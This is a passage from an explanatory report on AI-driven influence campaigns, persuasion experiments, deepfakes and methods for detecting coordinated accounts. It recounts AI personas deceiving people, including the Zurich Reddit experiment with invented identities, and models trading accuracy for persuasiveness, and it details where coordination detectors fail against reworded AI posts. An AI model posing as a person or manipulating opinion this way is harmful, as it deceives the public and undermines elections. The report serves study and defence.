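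The best-known Chinese leak concerns GoLaxy, a company with ties to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. In August 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University described its internal documents in the *New York Times*. The documents describe a system that would collect people's social media activity, build psychological profiles and produce messages suited to each target. They also describe work aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan. The company had gathered data on at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. GoLaxy denied running a bot network or building psychological profiles.

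If GoLaxy's system works as the documents describe, it comes closer to an adaptive AI swarm than anything in OpenAI's 2026 reports. But a company that wants government contracts has good reason to exaggerate how capable and widely used its product is. The documents are good evidence that the company intended to do this work and had started gathering the data, but much weaker evidence that the messages worked or that many real people saw them.

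### Which campaigns get counted

OpenAI can see only what people do with its own models, so its records can understate how much AI a campaign used, even in a well-documented case. OpenAI reports that its models did not write the Burke Institute's articles, but another company's model could have translated or drafted some of them. The operators of Dark Clark may also have made more campaign material with other tools.

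Operators who run open-weight models privately do not appear in these records. OpenAI has reported that China's "cyber special operations", a programme of online harassment and influence, emphasise running Chinese open-weight models locally. The two campaigns in its June report were therefore surprising, because they used American AI to attack American AI. OpenAI could not explain the choice. These operators were willing to send their plans to an American company, so they may well have been less careful than most.

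The number of known campaigns is a poor guide to how many exist. Suppose 100 campaigns use AI in a year, 60 through commercial services and 40 on downloaded models. If the companies catch half of the first group and nobody catches any of the second, the public hears about 30. The public would also hear about 30 if there were 1,000 campaigns and the companies caught a much smaller share. After OpenAI's first report on influence operations in 2024, Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University made a similar point in GZERO Media's *Generative influence*, warning against reading too much into a single report.

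The sample is probably also skewed in opposite directions. Journalists and fact-checkers tend to investigate what has already spread, so their cases overstate a typical campaign's reach. AI companies can catch a campaign before anyone has seen its posts, so they also find many failures. Both could miss a campaign that used a private model to persuade a few thousand people in closed groups.

American companies and researchers also publish more about Russia, China and Iran than about other states, though there are exceptions. OpenAI's 2024 report included an operation run by an Israeli firm. *AI-Enabled Influence Operation Against Iran* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a study by the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, of a network of X accounts that encouraged Iranians to overthrow their government. During Israel's air strikes in June 2025, the network posted an AI-made video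 that appeared to show the bombing of Tehran's Evin prison. It posted in large public communities on X and may have paid to promote its posts. After reviewing other explanations, the Citizen Lab judged it most likely that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor under its close supervision, was directing the network. The Citizen Lab based this judgment on indirect evidence and did not identify the agency.

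Many fakes are never linked to a known campaign. A week before the Storm-1516 video, Lead Stories' *Image Is NOT Real Time-Stamped Surveillance Camera Footage From James Talarico's House* (2026) debunked an AI-generated picture of the same candidate. The picture could have been made by a foreign operator, a local activist or a prankster, and unless someone finds out who made it, no count of influence operations will include it.

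Similar posts from many accounts don't prove that one operator is behind them, because supporters who copy a post they like can produce the same pattern as a group of fake accounts. IBTimes UK's *MAGA X Accounts Accused of 'Manufacturing' James Talarico's Hospital Scandal* (2026) reported on an analysis of 605 copied or nearly identical X posts that had helped spread a false rumour about Talarico. The analysis found no independent proof of coordination.

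#### Assessments of the midterms

Before Americans voted on 3 November 2026, Graphika, NewsGuard and Brandt assessed who made the Talarico video and how it spread. Their findings therefore do not take the election result into account.

The official assessment may take longer. A 2018 executive order gives the director of national intelligence 45 days after a federal election to assess foreign interference, which for these midterms means until 18 December, but the public may not see the result quickly. Intelligence agencies finished their assessment of the 2022 midterms that December, and the government released a declassified version a year later. The classified report that two senior Democrats described in October was also written before the vote.

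The American government also has fewer people looking for foreign influence campaigns. In 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the director of national intelligence announced plans to wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center. If officials report fewer campaigns in 2026 than in 2024, that could mean there were fewer, or that fewer officials were trying to find them.

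### The cases compared

None of these investigations counted the real people who saw AI-made material. The last column gives the nearest substitute in each case.

| Campaign | Operator and strength of attribution | What AI did | How the material spread | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Bandwagon | Probably a Chinese company working for provincial governments; institution not named | Comments, pictures, code and work reports | Probably fake X accounts | No meaningful spread found |
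| Tech and Tariffs | Probably in China, with signs of police links; institution unknown | Comments and cartoons | Probably fake X accounts | Category One |
| International Burke Institute | ChatGPT users very likely in Russia; institute's ownership unclear | Promotional posts, profile pictures and videos | Website, five or more social platforms | Low Category Three; 10,000 to 20,000 followers per Telegram channel |
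| Dark Clark | Russian; possible link to Prigozhin's successors | Mostly internal reports, plus fake leaks and audio scripts | Research centre with unwitting staff, fake emails, press | Category Five, partly through a hoax that needed no AI |
| Bogus Bylines | Iranian, probably a contractor; not identified | Edited articles, pitches and comments | About a dozen outlets and social media | Category Four for articles, Two for comments |
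| Talarico video | Storm-1516, high confidence | Very likely the video itself | Stolen identity, bots, a large real account, then chatbots | More than 850,000 displayed views in a day |
| Doppelgänger | Russian state contractor, from hacked correspondence | Research on sensitive issues, deepfakes | Fake news articles and bots | Some stories reached US politicians; more failures than successes |
| GoLaxy | Chinese company, from leaked documents; it denies the main claims | Profiling and tailored messages, according to the documents | Social media | No reliable figure |
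| Anti-government network in Iran | Israeli agency or contractor most likely; indirect evidence | Video of a prison bombing | X communities, possibly paid promotion | No count of real viewers |

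## What exposure does to opinions and votes

Investigators who exposed recent campaigns could count posts and sometimes views, but they could not tell whose opinions had changed. Researchers have studied changes in opinion mainly through experiments, usually in surveys and occasionally in people's own social media feeds.

### Articles written by a model

For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six articles from covert campaigns that probably came from Russia or Iran. They had GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, write three new articles on each topic, and surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021. Among people who had read no article on a topic, 24.4% agreed with the propagandists' main point, compared with 47.4% of those who read an original article and 43.5% of those who read one by GPT-3.

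Two of the 18 GPT-3 articles did not make the intended point. Without them, agreement rose to 45.6%, which did not differ significantly from the figure for the originals. The researchers reached 52.7% by improving the instructions and counting only the most successful article on each topic. But they chose those articles using the same survey results, so part of the lead over the originals is probably luck.

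The jump of about 20 points is less impressive than it sounds, because few people had firm views on these topics, which included whether Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for a wall on the US–Mexico border. Someone who knows nothing else about the matter may well agree after reading that it had.

Researchers were able to study a real campaign before and after it adopted AI by looking at DC Weekly, the fake American news site that published the story about Zelensky's yachts. The site had mostly copied articles from other outlets, but in September 2023 it began rewriting them with an OpenAI model. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) found in *Generative propaganda* that its daily output then rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. They also had 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the change. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the articles'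 main points. The AI-assisted articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A survey of that size could miss a small loss of persuasiveness, and the operators also changed which outlets they copied. Still, both studies suggest that AI mainly lets an operator publish more articles, each about as persuasive as before.

### Conversations

An AI agent can also argue with individual people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the message or conversation. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinion by about 7 points, and a conversation with the same model by about 10. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's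 effect remained.

Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average, which counts against the fear that tailored messages will be far more persuasive than general ones. Extra training mattered more, raising the persuasive effect of a small downloadable model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with one version of GPT-4o. An operator would therefore not need an AI company's service.

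The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, whether or not the claims were true. When the researchers told a newer version of GPT-4o to argue this way, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

Preferences between candidates seem harder to move. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American trials, chatting with an AI for about six minutes moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. About a third of the effect across the experiments remained more than a month later.

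*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points and the AI by about 13. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a chat about something else, while a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

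The AI's advantage came largely from speed and volume. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. An agent posing as Margaret, the invented retired nurse, would face much the same limit, because instant 300-word replies would probably make people suspect that she wasn't real. The agent could still be as persuasive as a very good human persuader while holding many conversations at once.

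The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### Why a paid reader differs from someone scrolling

The participants in all these experiments had agreed to take part, usually for money, and knew they would be asked questions. They read articles or held conversations that the researchers had set up, and most gave their opinions straight afterwards. Someone scrolling through a feed may see a post for only a second or two, among unrelated posts, and isn't asked about it afterwards.

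Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to allow for this in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In their first survey experiment, a chatbot argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Support immediately rose by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that remained a month later. A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case worked about as well.

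The researchers then asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would remain if people saw it as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. Nobody measured this share, and the experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%.

Getting people to talk is another obstacle. When Chen and colleagues advertised a political chat on Meta's platforms and offered a dollar for taking part, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement wrote at least two messages. A persona account can avoid part of this problem by replying to people who are already arguing.

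Secrecy could also make a covert campaign more persuasive than these experiments suggest. Participants in the experiments by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Posing as a person may not help much, though. Chen and colleagues had their chatbot tell some participants it was human and others it was an AI, and it was practically as persuasive either way. A warning about persuasion may matter more. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which some participants received such a warning before the chat, and a covert operator would not give one.

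### Whether a fake video beats a written lie

In experiments, David Rand and his colleagues at MIT found that video had only a modestly larger effect on political opinions than text, according to MIT News. People tend to assume the difference is much larger.

Two survey experiments with 5,724 American respondents tested the effects of deepfakes in autumn 2020. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that participants saw an invented political scandal in a feed that resembled Facebook's. Gaskell's *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?* gives figures from what appears to be the same research. The fake scandal, about Senator Elizabeth Warren, deceived 42% of people as video, 44% as audio and 42% as text. The video harmed opinions of her only slightly more than the other versions.

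Dan (2025) got a different result in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, an experiment with 2,085 people. Fake videos that suggested a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice substantially damaged reputations, but text-only fakes did not. Deepfakes had improved considerably since 2020, which may explain part of the difference. The studies also depicted different people, and voters who already have strong feelings about a well-known senator are less likely to change their minds.

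AI-generated images did not have a general advantage either. *Beyond textual disinformation* (Hameleers and van der Meer, 2026) compared text, AI-generated still images and real videos taken out of context, using two topics and 982 American participants. Participants found out-of-context video more credible and engaging than text when the topic was the war in Ukraine, but not when it was a missing airliner. The only clear advantage for visual material therefore came from real footage.

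Deepfakes seem able to persuade as well as genuine recordings. Researchers at Utah Valley University made some over a weekend on an old laptop, using video of two people reading the same script (TechBuzz News, 2026). The fakes swayed opinion as effectively as real media, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. For a false accusation like the one against James Talarico, the comparison with real recordings may matter more than the comparison with text, because the video has to substitute for a real witness.

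A video can also influence viewers who know it is fake. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) describes three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, in which people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral offence. The confession still affected viewers whom the researchers had warned. In another set of experiments, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, warnings did make viewers more likely to consider a video fake and less likely to rely on it.

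Outside the laboratory, people may not consider whether a recording was made with AI. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines comments on an AI-made recording that an Israeli news presenter posted in March 2024, in which Sudan's military leader, General al-Burhan, seemed to order an attack on civilians. Only 10.3% of the comments mentioned AI. Commenters mostly judged the recording by who had posted it and whether it suited their politics, and some accepted it as real but rejected the presenter's interpretation. People who comment are not a typical audience, but no researcher had prompted these commenters to look for flaws.

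### Doubt about genuine recordings

Deepfakes may also help politicians who dismiss true reports as fake, a benefit called the "liar's dividend". Schiff and colleagues tested this in *Liar's Dividend* with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about real scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. When the evidence was a written report, calling it misinformation won back more support than apologising or staying silent. The same claim largely failed when the evidence was video.

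That protection may be weakening. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) found that politicians may now be able to discredit genuine video by calling it fake. One experiment does not overturn the earlier result, which rested on five, but people have more reason to believe the excuse now that anyone can make a convincing fake.

There is less evidence that fakes destroy trust in news generally. Schiff and colleagues found no drop in trust in the media. For *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues worked with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* to show some readers how hard it is to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones. These readers' trust in news, including the newspaper itself, fell by 0.1 standard deviations. Yet their daily visits to its digital content rose by 2.5%, and after five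 months subscriber retention was 1.1% higher. People who worry about fakes apparently value a source that checks its pictures, even if they trust it slightly less. Subscribers to a serious newspaper already have such a source, so people who get their news from a feed might react differently.

### Apparent agreement

A hundred persona accounts can make a view look popular even if none of their posts is persuasive. Solomon Asch studied the pressure to agree with a group in the 1950s by asking people which of three lines matched a fourth. Before each participant answered, a group of actors gave the same wrong answer aloud. Participants went along with the group about a third of the time, although people almost never made the mistake alone. When one other person answered correctly, participants made about a quarter as many errors. One neighbour who openly objects to the shopping centre may therefore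 weaken the effect of many who praise it.

Groups can also shift political opinions. Daniel Mallinson and Peter Hatemi (2018) held small group discussions about a local controversy that participants felt strongly about. A third of participants changed their opinion when other people in the room gave them new information, while about 10% responded to social pressure alone and another 10% to information alone. The experiment involved only a few dozen people, who met face to face.

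Apparent majorities can also silence people. In the 1970s the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed a "spiral of silence", in which people who think they are in the minority speak up less, which makes their side look even smaller. Jörg Matthes and colleagues (2018) pooled 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a small average correlation (0.10) between how much support people thought their opinion had and how willing they were to express it. Perceived support therefore accounted for about 1% of the differences in willingness to speak. Some of the studies only asked people whether they would speak up.

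Beliefs about other people's views can matter much more when they keep people from doing something they already want to do. In an experiment in Saudi Arabia, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that most young married men privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. Telling them the true level of support raised the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service from 23% to 32%. Months later, the wives of men who had been told this were also more likely to have applied for a job outside the home.

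The men had good reason to trust that information, because it came from a survey of the people in the room. Agreement among strangers under a post is weaker evidence of what the neighbours think. The experiment with false upvotes showed that people respond to approval from strangers, but voting for a comment is very different from changing a political opinion. None of these experiments surrounded a person with invented neighbours for months, as a swarm would attempt to do.

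### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers from the University of Zurich came closer to that situation in an experiment they ran without asking permission. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used AI to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind.

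The AI's comments used invented identities and experiences. One account claimed to be a male rape survivor, another a trauma counsellor and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second model first guessed the recipient's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their previous posts.

According to the researchers' draft, comments tailored in this way earned deltas 18% of the time, generic AI comments 17% and comments imitating the forum's style 9%, compared with about 3% for human users. Tailored comments did only slightly better than generic ones, which is consistent with the small benefit of personalisation in the British experiments.

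The comparison with human users is much less reliable. The researchers did not randomly assign human and AI comments to the same posts, and the human figure included quick remarks from casual visitors. A delta records what someone says in public, not what they believe a month later. The forum also attracts people who are willing to change their minds. After the protests, the researchers decided not to publish the study, so it never went through peer review.

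The study shows that AI accounts could take part in a busy, well-moderated community for months without its members noticing. In an ordinary experiment, researchers would have had to explain the deception afterwards to participants who saw several of the invented stories.

The researchers acted unethically by experimenting on the forum's members without their consent. They falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent, and they broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments. The university's ethics committee had called the project exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended and told members in April 2025. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment morally and legally wrong,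 and the university formally warned the lead researcher.

### What reordering a feed does

Other researchers have changed real feeds with the users' consent. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, recruited 1,256 X users for a ten-day experiment during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes, and the researchers' software moved those posts up or down in each feed without deleting any.

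Participants who saw more of the hostile posts felt about two points colder towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw fewer felt about two points warmer, according to Northeastern University. The effect is small, but the users were reading real posts in their own feeds, and only the order of the posts changed.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to either X's algorithmic "For You" feed or its chronological "Following" feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved views on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, the share with a negative view of President Zelensky rose from 33.4% to 40.9%. Neither party loyalty nor hostility towards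 the other party changed.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The researchers think this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. This could also explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no political effect from turning their algorithms off. But only about a quarter of X users in the sample had chosen the chronological feed, and they may differ from the others in ways the researchers could not measure.

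Winning followers may therefore have a longer-lasting effect for an operator than getting one post into many feeds. But neither experiment shows what an operator could achieve, because the researchers reordered entire feeds for days or weeks, while an influence operation can usually affect only a few of the posts a person sees.

### The sceptics and the swarm

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. They pointed out that false stories were already plentiful and that most people paid them little attention, so producing more would not create more demand. They also thought that better-made fakes would add little to crude ones that already worked, and that tailored messages had not proved much more persuasive than general ones.

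Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reached a similar conclusion in 2024 after examining 78 uses of AI in that year's elections around the world. Half were not meant to deceive, and most of the deceptive ones could have been done cheaply without AI. *Generative Propaganda*, an interview study in India and Taiwan, also found that Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious because they wanted to persuade people without the legal and reputational risks of deceiving them.

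The experiments mostly support the sceptics on individual pieces of content. AI-written propaganda is about as persuasive as human-written propaganda, personalisation adds little, and video is not reliably more persuasive than text. The sceptics are also right that attention is scarce. Even Hackenburg and colleagues, whose 2026 experiments found AI more persuasive than champion debaters, argue that the size of an audience can matter more than the persuasiveness of a message.

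Schroeder and colleagues, writing in *Science*, expect AI swarms to change the effects of exposure, less through better fakes than through thousands of personas that join communities, hold conversations and create a false consensus. The experiments on conversation give this forecast some support, since a chat moved opinions 41% to 52% more than a written message. The Reddit comments show that AI can enter a community unnoticed. NATO StratCom COE's *Beyond Spam Bots* adds that automated campaigns could adjust themselves faster than defenders can respond, but its tests measured what language models would produce, not how audiences reacted.

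The sceptics' evidence from 2023 and 2024 predates this kind of campaign, so it can't rule out an effect. But the argument that swarms change opinions lacks its most important evidence, a measurement of how months of contact with many hidden AI personas affects people. Opinions do shift in simulated populations, though the simulations' rules make a shift likely. Repeated contact could keep renewing an effect that would otherwise fade, or people could tire of the personas and mute them.

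### From views to votes

The false accusation against James Talarico had more than 850,000 displayed views in its first day, two weeks before the election. A rough estimate of how many votes it changed needs four further numbers:

voters changed = V × h × t × e × f

- V is the number of displayed views.
- h is the number of different real people who watched, as a share of V.
- t is the share of those people who voted in Texas.
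- e is the change in opinion that a survey experiment would find.
- f is the share of that change that survives outside the survey.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| V, displayed views | 850,000 | 850,000 | 850,000 |
| h, real viewers | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| t, Texas voters | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| e, effect in a survey | 5 points | 5 points | 13 points |
| f, share that survives | 1% | 14% | 60% |
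| Voters changed | about 2 | about 600 | about 33,000 |

The middle column works out as 850,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.14 = 595.

The values for h and t are guesses, because X has not published who watched. The values for e come from the immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues, which measured an effect of 13 points immediately and about 5 points a month later. The values for f are the lowest, median and highest answers from their experts. The estimate also assumes that a change in opinion becomes a change in vote and that no voter reacts by supporting Talarico more firmly.

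Some of these assumptions overstate the operators' influence. The experts were thinking of an advertisement that people have to watch, whereas X users can scroll past a video. Voters also tend to be less willing to change their preferred candidate than their opinion about college fees. But an accusation of child abuse could do more damage than an ordinary political message. The figure of 850,000 also leaves out later views, copies on other platforms, news coverage and the chatbots that repeated the claim.

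If each of these voters switched from Talarico to his opponent, the gap would change by two votes per person, or about 1,200 votes in the middle case and 66,000 in the high one. Texas's close 2018 Senate race was decided by about 215,000 votes, so an operator would need to change about 107,500 people's votes to reverse a similar result. At the middle effect of 0.7 percentage points per viewer (5 × 0.14), the video would have to reach more than 15 million Texas voters, nearly twice as many as voted in 2018.

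The value of f affects the estimate most. Chen and colleagues estimated that a month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and win about 21,000 votes if f is 1%, the lowest expert answer. With the median answer of 14%, the same calculation gives 294,000 votes.

A few hundred votes can still decide an election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, so 269 of his voters there switching to Al Gore would have reversed the result.

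## Detecting coordination and marking synthetic media

Nobody can yet count the votes an influence campaign changes, so defenders focus on the earlier steps. They look for accounts that secretly work together, mark synthetic media so others can recognise it, and change the ranking and payment rules that reward fake popularity.

### How investigators find accounts that work together

A persona account can look ordinary on its own. Margaret posts about parking and jobs, as a real retired nurse might. Investigators therefore compare accounts with one another. They assume that each real user behaves a little differently online, an assumption that the research review *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) calls central to detection.

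The usual method for detecting coordination starts with a list of who shared what. Software links two accounts if they shared the same posts, web links or hashtags, or posted at the same times. The more they have in common, the stronger the link. Investigators then search the network for tight clusters. Some keep a separate layer for each kind of behaviour, which can reveal groups that a single combined network hides, according to *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025).

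Two accounts that share the same rare item are more suspicious than two that share a popular one. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, weight each item by

rarity = ln(1 + N/n)

N is the number of accounts, and n is the number that used the item. Suppose 1,000 accounts take part in the town's discussions. The table shows what four of them shared. One of the four is Keith, a second persona account run by the property developer's firm.

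| Post | Accounts that shared it | Rarity | Margaret | Keith | Baker | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood warning | 800 | 0.81 | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
| School team photograph | 500 | 1.10 | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cake recipe | 200 | 1.79 | | | Yes | |
| Book fair notice | 200 | 1.79 | | | | Yes |
| Blog post praising the developer | 10 | 4.62 | Yes | Yes | | |
| Article about shopping centre jobs | 10 | 4.62 | Yes | Yes | | |

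Margaret and Keith have two of their three posts in common, and so do the baker and the teacher. To compare the pairs, the software squares the rarity of each post that both accounts shared and adds up the squares. It then divides by the size of each account's list, which is the square root of the sum of all its squared rarities:

Margaret and Keith: (4.62² + 4.62²) ÷ (√(0.81² + 4.62² + 4.62²) × √(1.10² + 4.62² + 4.62²)) ≈ 0.98

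baker and teacher: (0.81² + 1.10²) ÷ (0.81² + 1.10² + 1.79²) ≈ 0.37

The scale runs from 0 to 1. Orlando and colleagues used the same kind of measure to compare what their simulated agents re-shared.

### Ruling out chance

A high score can still be innocent, because two people who share hundreds of popular posts will end up with similar lists. Silva and colleagues therefore estimate how similar each pair would be by chance. Their software creates two imaginary accounts that are as active as the real pair and gives them items at random, with popular items turning up more often. It repeats this 100,000 times and calculates

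p = (1 + β) ÷ (1 + 100,000)

where β is the number of imaginary pairs at least as similar as the real one.

Two accounts that each use ten hashtags typically have a hashtag similarity score of about 0.2 by chance, while two that each use 500 score above 0.9. In data from a Cuban operation, the researchers found two pairs of accounts, each with a score of about 0.74. Chance alone would produce a score at least that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair (p < 0.01), but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair (p > 0.9).

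Even a strict cut-off produces many false alarms with many pairs to check. A thousand accounts form 499,500 pairs, so if they all acted independently, about 5,000 pairs would have a p below 0.01. The researchers multiply the p values for re-shared posts, hashtags and links, and multiply again across all of an account's partners. The product ranks accounts by suspicion, but it is not the probability that an account is innocent.

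They tested the method on nine operations that platforms had already identified and measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen operation account ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best version averaged about 0.75, but it scored 1.0 on a Venezuelan operation, 0.97 on the Cuban one and 0.34 on one of the Iranian ones, where the ordinary accounts generally looked more coordinated than the operation's accounts.

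These scores cover only accounts that had shared enough to compare, about half of the 9,822 operation accounts and under 4% of the ordinary ones. Operation accounts therefore made up about half of the accounts tested. On a real platform they would be a far smaller share, so an account near the top of the list would be more likely to be innocent than in this test.

### When a language model rewrites every post

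Platforms exposed those nine operations before language models were in common use. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested detectors against AI-written campaigns. The researchers collected messages from 195 public Telegram channels about the Israel–Gaza and Iran–Israel conflicts and added small groups of invented channels. A language model wrote posts for the invented channels, some pushing a fictional claim and others on ordinary topics as cover. The researchers so knew exactly which channels belonged to the campaign, which is rarely possible with real operations.

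| What the detector compares | AUC in favourable conditions | AUC in difficult conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00, copied posts | 0.36 to 0.53, reworded posts |
| Links | 1.00, shared link | No better than guessing, no shared link |
| Posting times | 0.95 to 0.97, posts close together | 0.42 to 0.54, posts spread out |
| Similar words | 0.86 to 0.93, reworded posts with distinctive names | 0.74 to 0.80, vague claims without such names |
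| Similar meaning | 1.00, frequent campaign posts | 0.87 to 0.94, infrequent campaign posts |

The last detector converts each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so an English post and its Russian translation get similar numbers. It found every campaign that posted its message often, including those that used both languages.

The detector is much less useful in practice for quieter campaigns, even though its scores look respectable. On average, at most one of the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious belonged to the campaign. To catch 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the real channels.

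The detector wrongly flagged 30% of channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. The detector of similar words made different errors, wrongly flagging five of the eight Israeli channels during the Iran–Israel war. Channels that repeat the same sources are the most likely to look like a campaign, so a platform that relied on such a detector could penalise particular political communities.

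Antonakaki and Ioannidis also placed campaigns in a simulated Telegram where AI agents wrote the ordinary posts too, and every detector failed. Posts in the simulated channels were so similar that the channels' typical coordination score was about 40 times that of real channels. Some channels also repeated a campaign's claims after seeing them, which made them look like part of it.

The test probably makes detection look harder than it is for a platform. Outsiders see only public posts, while a platform can also check whether thirty accounts log in from the same device or pay with the same card. But the test probably also leaves out one difficulty, because real operators can adapt after a platform removes their accounts.

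### Automation without deceit

Investigators have long treated signs of automation, such as posting at all hours, as evidence that an account is fake. Those signs now mean less because real people use AI agents too. Scripps News' *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026) describes people letting agents book restaurants, plan trips and organise their inboxes. None of those tasks involves posting, but for *What is a social media AI agent?*, Rodrigue (2026) interviewed social media professionals who already use agents in their work. Her article appeared on the blog of Hootsuite, which sells social media software.

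The posts themselves also provide indirect evidence. Hutchinson (2026), in *Can social media platforms survive the flood of AI content?*, reports that Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI text, estimated that 41% of LinkedIn posts showed signs of AI generation. Agents didn't necessarily publish these posts, and many probably express their authors' real opinions. Hutchinson (2026), in *Can the apps stop AI slop?*, points out that platforms encourage people to use AI even as they try to limit the resulting flood of posts.

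Suppose the baker is too busy to argue about the playing fields and has an agent answer comments for him. His account is automated, but he is a real person and the opinions are his. If thirty of his neighbours use the same agent, their replies may also sound alike. But Margaret's account is deceptive even if an employee of the firm types every word.

Platforms need to find out who controls an account and whether that person is hiding their role. Schroeder and colleagues see a legitimate place for personal AI tools that disclose what they are and don't impersonate anyone, for example to help people who lack time or don't speak the language well. A disclosure rule would help honest users, but someone running a covert campaign could ignore it. Some honest users would also forget to disclose, so a missing label would be weak evidence of a campaign.

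### Watching for improbable agreement

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor live traffic continuously for statistically improbable coordination and to let outsiders audit the results. The software would look for hidden clusters of agents and for accounts that drift towards the same narrative. It would judge whether accounts act independently, so nobody would have to decide whether their claims are true. Schroeder and colleagues expect some campaigns to get through, so they aim to make campaigns more expensive and easier to discover.

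Real movements also produce sudden agreement. If the council announces a vote on the playing fields, hundreds of parents may share the same petition that evening, using words the parents' association suggested. A detector would correctly flag that they aren't acting independently, but they aren't hiding anything. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cautions that not all coordination comes from manipulation. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mistake shared interests for coordination because it does not account for topics or communities.

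A suspicious cluster is thus a good reason to investigate accounts, but not to remove them automatically. Schroeder and colleagues want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account and to have a process for correcting mistakes. They also warn that governments could enforce badly designed rules selectively, and that people could discredit real opponents by calling them bots.

Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields" that label posts from likely swarms and let users hide them. A swarm could abuse this by falsely reporting its opponents. They also propose that defensive AI agents post clearly labelled replies to a campaign. They consider this perhaps the most dangerous countermeasure, because a government could use it to suppress dissent, and would allow it only under independent oversight.

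They also propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would share evidence in a standard form. Approved researchers would work with privacy-protected data, and the network would publish verified reports that regulators could act on. Each platform may see only part of a campaign, so pooling evidence could reveal campaigns that no platform would find alone. The observatory would still depend on platforms for much of its data, and its reports would have little influence if people thought a government or company controlled it.

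### Detecting synthetic media

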